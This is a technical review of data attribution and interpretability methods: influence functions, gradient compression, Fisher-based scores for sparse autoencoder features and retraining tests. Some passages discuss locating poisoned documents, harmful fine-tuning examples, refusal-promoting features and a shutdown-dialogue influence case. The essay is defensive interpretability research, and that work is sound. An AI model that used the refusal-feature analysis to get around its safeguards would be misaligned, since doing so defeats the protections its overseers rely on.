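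For this reason, Hu and colleagues recommend first choosing the damping, using a large projection and a small validation set, and then setting m to a multiple of the effective dimension at that damping. Multiples between 10 and 100 were enough in their experiments. If the same rule held for language models, 4,096 stored numbers per layer would be enough only for layers with an effective dimension below about 410 at a multiple of 10, or about 41 at a multiple of 100. A factored projection might need more stored numbers.

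This interaction also explains why, in the TRAK paper, Park and colleagues found that the LDS on an image classifier rose as they lengthened the projection, then fell beyond a certain length. They suggested that a short projection itself has a regularising effect. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the damping as well. TRAK with 8,192-entry projections did badly under weak damping, but once they tuned the damping, longer projections gave a better LDS. A longer projection retains more of the flat directions, so errors in them grow when damping is too weak. Comparing projection lengths at a single damping value can therefore be misleading about which length is best.

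The first stage of this tuning is hard to do on a large language model because measuring the LDS requires retraining. Wang and colleagues propose an indicator for choosing the damping without retrained models, and it worked on several standard benchmarks. These benchmarks use small models (the largest in their main study was GPT-2), so it is uncertain how well the chosen damping would work on a model with billions of parameters.

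### Applying the curvature before compressing

Heo and colleagues instead apply the inverse before shortening the gradients. They multiply both gradients by (G + λI)^(−1/2), a step they call half-whitening. The influence score is then an ordinary inner product of the two results, which a random projection preserves on average. Applying the matrix to full gradients is difficult, so they use EK-FAC.

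They then use the training gradients to choose which directions to keep. By their criterion, the best linear compression to k numbers keeps the k directions in which the half-whitened training gradients are largest on average. If the average outer product of the training gradients equals G, the size in direction j is λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ), the same term as in the effective dimension. In the four-eigenvalue example with λ = 0.01, keeping two directions discards 0.59 of the total of 2.49.

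The criterion is based on the worst possible query but an average over training texts. A direction that matters for only a dozen poisoned documents in a corpus of a million would add little to that average, so the compression could discard it even though a safety researcher might be looking for those documents.

Their method, EOGP, stores only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus one scale per layer. On GPT-2, EOGP at 96 kilobytes per text had a higher LDS than every other compression method they tested at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one setting reduces each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes.

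For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they could measure only how well the compressed rankings agreed with those from EK-FAC. On GPT-2, agreement on the top 20 texts had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across the configurations they tested, so it is a reasonable measure of compression quality. But it can't reveal errors in the EK-FAC rankings.

### Documents outside the search

However well gradients are compressed, attribution can only identify documents whose gradients were computed. In *GraSS*, Hu and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a random billion-token subset of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Llama's pretraining data has about 15 trillion tokens and isn't public, so they assumed that it includes most of OpenWebText. If so, the search covered about one part in 15,000 of that data. If a hundred documents spread randomly through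 the pretraining data were responsible for a behaviour, the search would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

Their published example is a passage about jailed journalists and privacy policies, retrieved for the prompt "To improve data privacy". They chose it as the most relevant of the top ten results after removing outliers such as error messages. The example shows that the method can retrieve related text, but it provides little evidence about where Llama learned its answer.

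A random sample can still be used to estimate averages, such as the mean influence of news articles compared with computer code, but it is much worse for finding the most influential document. Grosse and colleagues found that the largest influence scores roughly follow a power law, so extreme scores are rare but can be very large. If the share of texts with scores above s fell as 1/s², the top score in a corpus 10,000 times larger than the sample would typically be about 100 times the sample's top score.

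Grosse and colleagues also searched part of the corpus selected by TF-IDF, a keyword method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. This finds texts that repeat the query's wording much more efficiently than random sampling. But the story about Hal, the top text for the shutdown dialogue, shares few words with it. A keyword filter is likely to exclude such texts before anyone computes their influence, so its results can't show that a model learned a behaviour from similar wording rather than a shared theme. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus and probably missed sequences more influential than those they reported.

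## Fisher-based attribution to sparse features

A Fisher-based attribution doesn't require searching the training data or inverting a matrix. When researchers use one to score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the attribution's value depends on how well the SAE describes the model and how large a change they make.

### From token probabilities back to a feature

Removing a feature of strength a and direction d changes the layer's activation h by −a d. The predicted KL divergence follows from this change:

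1. Multiply the change by J, the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to h. This gives the approximate change in the final hidden state.
2. Multiply the result by W, which turns hidden states into logits. This gives the change in every token's logit.
3. Take the variance of these logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its current probability. Half of the variance is the predicted KL divergence.

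In matrix form, the score is

½ a² dᵀF_h d, with F_h = Jᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W J.

*FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering models by editing their activations, derives the same expression for how much an edit changes the model's output distribution. The change depends on the edit's length under F_h, which can be very different from its ordinary length.

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and removing a feature lowers the logit of A by 1. The variance is 0.09, so the predicted divergence is 0.045, compared with a true value of 0.059. If removing the feature lowered both logits by 1, the variance would be zero, correctly predicting no divergence because the probabilities would stay the same.

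A feature's activation size is a weaker guide because it depends on arbitrary units. Doubling one coordinate of h and halving the weights applied to it would leave the model's probabilities unchanged. This would change activation sizes but not Fisher scores.

Step 3 sums directly over the vocabulary, so computing the score doesn't require sampling tokens. Some calculations use only part of the vocabulary. For example, Picozzi kept the 512 most probable tokens, which held 90% of the probability on average, to find the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix at the last hidden state. If the score were computed this way, a feature that affected only the excluded tokens would score zero.

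Automatic differentiation can complete steps 1 and 2 in one pass through the network, without building J. Running the model with the feature removed takes a similar amount of computation and gives the exact divergence, so the prediction saves little for a single feature. It saves much more for combinations, because 16 passes give the logit changes for 16 features, which are enough to predict the divergence from removing any of the 65,536 possible subsets.

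### The 303 ablations

Picozzi's September 2026 study tested the score on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, using one SAE at layer 12 of 24. This SAE keeps the 32 strongest features for each token. Picozzi selected 71 features using one set of texts, and 57 of them were active in a separate set of 18 groups of texts. Setting each active feature to zero in turn gave 303 ablations. For each ablation, Picozzi predicted the KL divergence and then measured it over the full vocabulary.

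The study also tested attribution patching, which multiplies a feature's contribution by the gradient of a chosen quantity to give a linear estimate of how much that quantity would change if the feature were absent. The quantity was based on tokens that Picozzi had selected beforehand and the direction in which each should move. The Fisher-based competitor measures how selective a feature's effect is. It is the square of the attribution patching estimate divided by the product a² dᵀF_h d.

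The table shows correlations with the measured outcomes.

| Outcome to predict | Fisher-based score | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.997 (predicted divergence) | 0.896 (activation magnitude) |
| Share of the probability change that falls on the selected tokens | 0.935 (selectivity ratio) | 0.506 (attribution patching) |
| Agreement with the expected directions of change | 0.746 (selectivity ratio) | 0.354 (attribution patching) |
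| Absolute signed effect | 0.525 (selectivity ratio) | 0.987 (attribution patching) |

Attribution patching was much better at predicting the absolute signed effect, as expected from the formulas. Suppose one feature changes the chosen quantity by 1 and has a Fisher weight (a² dᵀF_h d) of 1, while another changes it by 0.1 and has a weight of 0.005. Their selectivity ratios are 1 and 2, so the second feature ranks higher even though its effect is ten times smaller. Attribution patching is therefore the better choice for finding which features contribute most to a refusal. The Fisher score is more useful for finding features that affect the output in any way, or for choosing an intervention with few side effects.

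The 0.997 is impressive, but activation magnitude already reached 0.896, so the task was fairly easy. Each ablation removed only one of 32 active features, which was probably a small enough change for the quadratic approximation to work well. The study tested one small model, one layer and one SAE, and it measured only next-token effects. It did not test whether the scores predict the effect of removing several features at once.

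A high correlation doesn't show that the features' labels are correct either. The formula applies to any direction, including a random one, so it would probably predict the effect of removing a meaningless feature just as well.

### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. If b is a constant offset and e is the part that the SAE misses, then

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + e.

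The vector e is the reconstruction error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measure it as a share of the activation's squared length, ‖e‖²/‖h‖². Other papers report explained variance, which compares the error with how much activations vary around their mean. The first measure can make the same error look much smaller. If the average squared length is 100 and the mean accounts for 80 of it, the variance is 20. An average squared error of 10 is then only 10% of the squared length, but the explained variance is 50%.

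Neither measure captures how much the missing part matters to the output. Its predicted effect on the output is ½ eᵀF_h e, so a short error in a sensitive direction can matter more than a long one in a direction that barely affects the logits. Zaher and colleagues point out that SAEs are normally trained to minimise squared error, which doesn't directly favour preserving the sensitive directions. They also cite earlier evidence that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times more than a random change of the same length. This suggests that reconstruction errors often affect the output more than their length implies.

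A larger dictionary reduces the error more in some layers than in others. Zaher and colleagues compared 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Measures of the activations' geometry, such as how many dimensions they occupy locally and how strongly they curve, predicted how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew. In separate experiments on 150 artificial datasets, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell, while curvature governed the error left at the largest dictionary size. A sum of a few straight directions may therefore leave some error on a curved set of activations at any practical dictionary size. Zaher and colleagues measured squared error and did not compute F_h, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error affects the output.

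### What a list of top features leaves out

Reports on SAE features usually list only the highest-scoring ones, leaving out the weaker features and the reconstruction error. Suppose 32 features are active on a token. Two have a Fisher weight of 1, and removing either alone has an effect of 0.5. The other 30 each have a weight of 0.04, and removing any one alone has an effect of only 0.02.

If the 30 weak features affect the logits in unrelated ways, removing all of them has a total effect of 0.6, which is larger than the effect of removing either top feature. If each pair has an overlap of 0.1, the total rises to 2.3, which is more than removing both top features could produce, even if they changed the logits in the same way. Overlap here is the correlation between two removals' logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. A list of the strongest features could therefore miss a behaviour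 that depends on many weak ones.

Dropping eigenvectors of F_h can only lower the total effect, but dropping SAE features can raise or lower it because the features overlap. For example, a dropped feature might cancel most of a kept feature's effect.

### Two features with an overlap of 0.8

For two removals Δ₁ and Δ₂, the predicted joint cost is

½ Δ₁ᵀF_hΔ₁ + ½ Δ₂ᵀF_hΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀF_hΔ₂.

If both removals have a Fisher weight of 1, each has a score of 0.5 on its own, and the two scores sum to 1. The joint score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8 if the overlap is +0.8, and 0.2 if it is −0.8.

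Two features could have a positive overlap if both raise the probability of a refusal. Removing both then moves the logits almost twice as far as removing one, and because the score grows with the square of the distance, the sum of the single-feature scores is too low. The overlap could be negative if one feature promotes refusal and the other promotes compliance. Removing both then leaves the balance almost unchanged, so the sum is too high. The single-feature scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which case applies. Publishing the overlaps alongside the scores would solve this problem.

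These interactions occur even if everything between the features and the logits is linear, because they come from the squared term in the KL approximation. In that linear case, the effects of the two removals on a logit difference add up exactly, so a logit difference is a better choice than KL divergence for dividing a behaviour among several features.

Real networks also have nonlinear interactions. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two features is active. If both are active, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both ends the refusal. Small changes to either feature have no effect, so F_h gives a score of zero to each feature and to the pair, and listing the overlaps would not help. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a less extreme example, in which the combination of a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature corresponds to text about Starbucks. Its modified SAE represents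 such combinations explicitly because neither feature alone is enough to recover the meaning.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded a numerical measure of behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They left the reconstruction error and all features outside those 16 in place. They fitted a model that adds up one effect per feature, and tested it on subsets not used in the fitting.

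The additive model left some behaviour unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it missed about 2% of the variance with the original features and about 12% after they were rotated within the same subspace. Across the 18 settings in the main comparison, adding a term for each pair of features raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions mattered more for combinations of several steering directions on a difficult question-answering benchmark, where pair terms raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

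These results are encouraging for additive explanations of a single behaviour, but they don't justify adding up ordinary ablation scores. Ma and colleagues fitted each feature's effect to 256 measured subsets, so the fitted effect is an average over many combinations of the other features, whereas a standard ablation removes one feature while all the others are present. In the example where either feature alone is enough to cause refusal, both fitted effects would be positive but both ablation scores would be zero.

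### Do SAEs find meaningful features?

Even accurate scores are of limited use if the features don't match how the model works. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover the true features, using artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, so an SAE might miss a feature for a rare harmful behaviour.

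They also compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions they partly froze at random values. In the strongest of these baselines, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
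| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling this baseline random is a little misleading, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. With fixed directions, explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning did improve the features. But a fully trained SAE and a heavily restricted one scored nearly the same on the standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves.

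In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the result but attributes part of it to the automated method for labelling features. The commenter also notes that all three example features from random models responded to single tokens. Such features are easy to label but don't require the model to have learned anything.

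Measures of SAE quality can themselves be unreliable. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of these measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the others were noisier than the field had assumed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when SAEs were trained on limited compute, their reconstruction error could appear stable even though the similarity of their feature directions across random seeds was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries. In such cases, a list of top features could depend heavily on the seed.

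Some of the failure may come from how people train SAEs. Picozzi planted known features in real activations from Pythia-410M and changed the optimiser's updates to account for features that tend to be active together. The average match between learned and planted features rose from 0.17 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The rotation experiment by Ma and colleagues is also some evidence that learned directions are special, because the effects of learned directions added up better than those of rotated ones in all 18 settings. But Ma and colleagues did not test the partly frozen SAEs, which are the more demanding comparison.

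Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs by separating two uses. When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods often do better. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform classifiers built directly on the activations. But SAEs can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for, which simpler methods are less able to do. It seems reasonable to use Fisher scores this way too. A high-scoring feature can suggest a hypothesis about the model, which the researcher can then test by removing the feature and reading the new output.

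### Large interventions

The quadratic approximation uses the model's probabilities and derivatives before the change, so it can fail badly when the model starts out almost certain. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.999, and removing one feature lowers the logit of refusal by 10. The probability of refusal falls to 0.04, and the true KL divergence is 3.1. The variance of the logit change under the original probabilities is 100 × 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1. The predicted divergence is half this variance, 0.05, which is more than 60 times too small. A linear estimate of the logit difference would be exact here.

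The predicted divergence can also be too high. If token A has a probability of 0.9 and an intervention raises its logit by 4, the predicted divergence is 0.72 but the true value is 0.30, because the probability can't rise above 1.

Picozzi derives the next term in the approximation, which grows with the cube of the step. One part of it comes from the skew of the logit changes under the original probabilities, and the other from the curvature of the network between the altered layer and the output. The curvature part is important in the middle of a network. In a check on four prompts, including it reduced the average error in the cubic term from 0.345 to 0.018. Even with the cubic term, the approximation is still unreliable for large steps. In the example with token A, adding the term changes the predicted KL divergence from 0.72 to −0.05, which is impossible because a KL divergence can't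 be negative.

Picozzi also measured how predictions become less accurate as interventions grow. For 11 models, he used F_h to predict how much less Fisher-based steering would disturb the rest of the output than ordinary gradient steering would. The measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one for the smallest interventions and 76% for interventions ten times larger. This percentage fell in every model.

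For large steps, it is more accurate to recompute the Fisher length at several points between the original and altered activations and add up the lengths. In the refusal example, half the squared length of this path is 3.5, much closer to the true divergence of 3.1 than the original estimate of 0.05. Recomputing the length requires more passes through the network, so measuring the divergence directly is usually simpler for a single ablation.

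### Sensitivity to the prompt

The same calculation, applied to the prompt's embeddings, can estimate how easily added context changes an answer. Earlier work defined a model's susceptibility on a question as the KL divergence between its answer distributions with and without a context, averaged over many contexts. Measuring this takes hundreds of runs per question. In *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) replace this measure with the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the Fisher matrix for the question's embeddings.

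The trace follows from the quadratic approximation if contexts shift the embeddings by zero on average, with equal and independent variation in every direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical reason for this assumption. They also keep only the most probable answer tokens. These simplifications cut the time to score 48,800 questions with Llama-3-8B from 10 hours to 20 minutes.

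On the instruction-tuned version of that model, the trace had a rank correlation of 0.76 with measured susceptibility for open questions and 0.47 for yes-or-no questions. For some other models, the correlation on yes-or-no questions was below 0.2. Measured susceptibility was also slightly but consistently lower for questions about real people and places than for questions about invented ones, which is a known pattern, but the trace was about the same for both. One possible reason is that real contexts affect particular directions, whereas the trace weights all directions equally. Adding a context is also a large change to the prompt, so the quadratic approximation may fail even if contexts do affect all directions equally.

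*Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by scoring specific edits. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by changing one token. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ordinary distance between embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the measured change in the next-token distribution. Adding up Fisher lengths along the straight path between the two prompts raised the average correlation to 0.84. This supports the path method for finite changes, but only for small models and the first token of the reply. Cavanagh and colleagues note that the method would need low-rank approximations to work on the largest models.

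### Effects over a long answer

Most of these scores measure a feature's effect on the next token, but safety researchers usually care about whole answers. The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over texts from the original model. Suppose removing one feature causes a divergence of 0.001 at every token of a 1,000-token answer, and removing another causes a divergence of 0.1 at the first token and none afterwards. The total divergence is 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, but a score computed only at the first token would be a hundred times higher for the second feature.

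Adding up the divergences still doesn't account for the consequences of choosing each token. Suppose removing a feature raises the probability that an answer begins with "Sure" from 0.1% to 2%, and every such answer gives dangerous instructions. If the feature affects only the first token, the divergence over the whole text is just 0.016, although dangerous answers become 20 times more common. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to generate complete answers and judge their content.

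Picozzi did test some longer texts. He steered four models and added up the next-token divergences along fixed continuations. The totals were three to six times lower with the Fisher-based method than with ordinary gradient steering. But the models received the fixed text at every step, not their own altered output, so the test did not measure how an unusual early word can affect the rest of the output.

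## Tests against retrained language models

Researchers need evidence independent of the influence scores to check whether the highest-scoring texts taught the model a behaviour. The most direct test is to train a model with and without those texts. This takes a lot of computation, so most such studies use small models or fine-tuning.

### Removing a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties they could filter for, such as grammatical constructions. They trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences with a given property. They then kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences probably helped with those questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

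The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked 5 million training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two sentences. The table shows the results for the largest training set. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten training sentences that had the property.

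| Property | Example | Questions lost after filtering | Questions gained | K-FAC | TrackStar | Plain gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 1 | 86 | 78 | 77 |
| Negative polarity words | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 33 | 1 | 51 | 45 | 35 |
| Wh-questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 191 | 49 | 50 | 15 | 37 |
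| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 354 | 103 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. TrackStar did worse than plain gradient similarity on wh-questions, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest method.

They also tested facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and counted a sentence as a hit only if it mentioned both entities. With the best method, 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts, and 26% were hits for one trained on Wikipedia. Of K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities.

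These percentages probably understate how well the methods did on facts. When the two entities in a fact were less common, the filter removed every sentence that mentioned either of them. A sentence about Warsaw alone could therefore count as a miss even though it was part of the data whose removal made the model lose the fact.

Some answers would have changed even without filtering, because the two models saw their data in different orders and the study used one random seed. Filtering lost 69 "there" questions and gained one, so most of those losses probably came from the removed sentences. On fact questions, the Wikipedia model lost 261 and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference, because removing "Warsaw" also removes a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Chance could also explain some of the gains. Either way, many of the 261 losses may have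 had little to do with the sentences about the fact being tested, in which case no attribution method could do well on them.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers decided whether a model had learned something. When they compared average instead of total log-probabilities, K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity words. Only eight questions remained for negative polarity words. The three methods ranked in the same order either way, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

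K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97, so correcting the eigenvalues made much less difference here than in the digit classifiers that Hong and colleagues studied. But when Sindlinger and colleagues used low-rank query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, the rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those based on random projection, though this check used only 16 questions per property. The precision of the top ten was at most six points below the best alternative, so two rankings can order most sentences differently and still have similar precision.

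### The keyword baseline

A keyword search is a useful baseline because it uses no information about the model. The standard choice is BM25, which is closely related to TF-IDF.

BM25 had a precision of 100% for reflexives, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It matched the best influence method on wh-questions and did worse than the best on everything else. The perfect score on reflexives follows from the design of the test. The two sentences in a reflexive question differ only in a word such as "himself", and the filter defined the property as containing a reflexive pronoun, so a search for that word always finds examples that pass the filter.

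This result shows that BM25 is good at finding sentences with "himself", but it doesn't show that those sentences had the most effect on the model. K-FAC's hits were also mostly literal matches, as 96% of the reflexive sentences in its top ten contained the same pronoun as the question.

### Misses that may be indirect evidence

Many of K-FAC's misses were still related to the question. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links a masculine pronoun to "boy", which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself". It could rank highly for that reason, or because its gradient happens to resemble the query's.

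The filtered models show that sentences with the property mattered, but not whether other sentences did too. To find out, researchers have to remove the indirectly related sentences and train again.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested the effect of removing high-influence sentences and retraining for 15 grammatical phenomena. The researchers trained five models, each with 67 million parameters and a different initialization, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon and model, they ranked the sentences by EK-FAC influence and set aside those that showed the phenomenon directly. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model with the same initial parameters and data order. They then measured accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used to compute the influence scores.

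For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell further than when the researchers removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest reduced accuracy less.

Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, whereas removing the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. The influential sentences therefore helped with that phenomenon in particular. They often shared grammatical structure with it, meeting the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

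For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. This doesn't mean that direct evidence matters less, because the researchers chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by influence, and the remaining direct sentences could still teach the same construction.

These results make it likely that many of the indirect hits in Sindlinger and colleagues' study were also real evidence, but the two studies define "indirect" differently. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* counts the sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect because its subject lacks a relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as direct because it contains a reflexive. The removal experiment is therefore evidence that near matches matter in general, but not that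 sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" do.

The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing data may only shift a weak preference. At least one exception was sentences with "only", on which the models scored 82%. Removing the influential sentences lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed. Because they removed 60,000 sentences at once, the result would look much the same if only a fraction of them mattered.

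### A negative result in fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They tested whether influence methods could find the training examples behind a given answer. They compared these methods with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the query.

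In one experiment, Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, and each query was a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was harmful.

| Harmful share of the data | Plain gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 95 | 93 | 98 |
| 25% | 29 | 41 | 53 | 98 |
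| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7 | 98 |

The influence methods also did badly at matching a sentence to training sentences with the same emotion (27% to 33% for Llama2-7B, compared with 89% for representation similarity). But they matched arithmetic problems by type of calculation at least 94% of the time with both models.

Li and colleagues used category labels as the correct answers, which is questionable for the emotion task because an angry sentence can also teach a model how to label a sad one. The labels are much better justified for the harmful data, because the harmful examples clearly changed the model's behavior. Llama2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of test requests after fine-tuning on harmless data and to 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. The influence methods failed to find the harmful examples.

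The test may have been easier for representation similarity than the table suggests, because the harmful requests came from one benchmark and can share phrasing. For example, a query about insider trading and the training example that representation similarity matched to it both began with "Give step-by-step instructions", so a keyword search might also have done well on this test.

### Do the proposed causes hold up?

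Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failure: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. If these were enough, influence functions should also have failed in the studies of grammar.

Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned language model has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to I/λ, where λ is the damping. The influence score would then be little more than a product of gradients. But the damped inverse equals 1/λ only in directions with no curvature. With damping of 0.01, it is 100 in those directions and about 0.99 in a direction with curvature 1. Li and colleagues estimate the difference between the damped inverse and I/λ as ‖H‖/λ², which is 10,000 in this example. The true difference is about 99. Their estimate is accurate only when the damping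 is much larger than the curvature.

The low rank doesn't make the inverse irrelevant, because training gradients tend to lie in the directions that have curvature. If the inverse made no difference, K-FAC could not have beaten plain gradient similarity on all four grammatical properties. Approximation error could still explain some of Li and colleagues' own results. LiSSA's accuracy was within about one point of the plain gradient product's in 16 of 18 comparisons, as we would expect if they used heavy damping or stopped the solver early.

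Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence methods was low and unstable as fine-tuning progressed. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model for one pass over the data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, after 14 to 17 of 40 passes. These models had probably not converged to a minimum of the training loss either, and the scores still found relevant sentences.

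Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data did, a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. Li and colleagues conclude that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. The experiment shows that distance is a poor measure of behavioural change, but an influence score also depends on the direction of movement, because it multiplies the predicted movement by the query gradient. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, and since 0.13² + 0.13² ≈ 0.18², they had moved in nearly perpendicular directions.

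Normalisation may be a better explanation. Both grammar studies correct for the size of each training gradient, but the formula Li and colleagues give does not. A random choice from data with 8% harmful examples would be right 8% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.1% suggests that a few harmless examples consistently outranked the rest, which can happen when their gradients are large.

Chang and colleagues found a similar collapse with TRAK. For each query, they took 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked sentence stating a given fact, then averaged this over queries. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per query, close to earlier published results, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the drop largely to the lack of normalisation and to the function TRAK uses in place of the loss. A method can therefore score well on a small or balanced set and fail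 when relevant texts are rare. Repeating Li and colleagues' harmful-data experiment with normalised scores would test whether the same explanation applies there.

### Facts and procedures

Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the texts that state a fact are also the ones that influence the model's answer. For 5,415 factual questions, they searched the 19.6 million sentences for those that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. On average, only 2.5 of the sentences stated each fact.

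BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that changed the model. Chang and colleagues measured the change by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Many of the influential texts mentioned a common name or the right type of answer without stating the fact. This is consistent with the many single-entity sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found.

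The extra training step isn't an independent test of TrackStar, though. One small step changes the answer's log-probability by roughly the dot product of that step and the query gradient, which is similar to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on one more text, not the effect of removing that text from the original training data. Removing it could have almost no effect if a thousand other documents state the same fact.

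Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. To compare facts with mathematical reasoning, they had each model answer 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope between two points.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence others, and the top documents often used formulas or code to show how to do the calculation. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned general procedures from such documents instead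 of retrieving answers.

That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking alone doesn't prove it. Questions of the same type also have similar wording and answer formats, which could explain part of the overlap in influence. And even if an answer doesn't appear in the top 500 documents, the model may still have learned from documents containing it, since redundant documents can each have a low score.

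Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining, but only with fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed influential examples and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or those ranked highest by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC, but it doesn't test the claim about pretraining.

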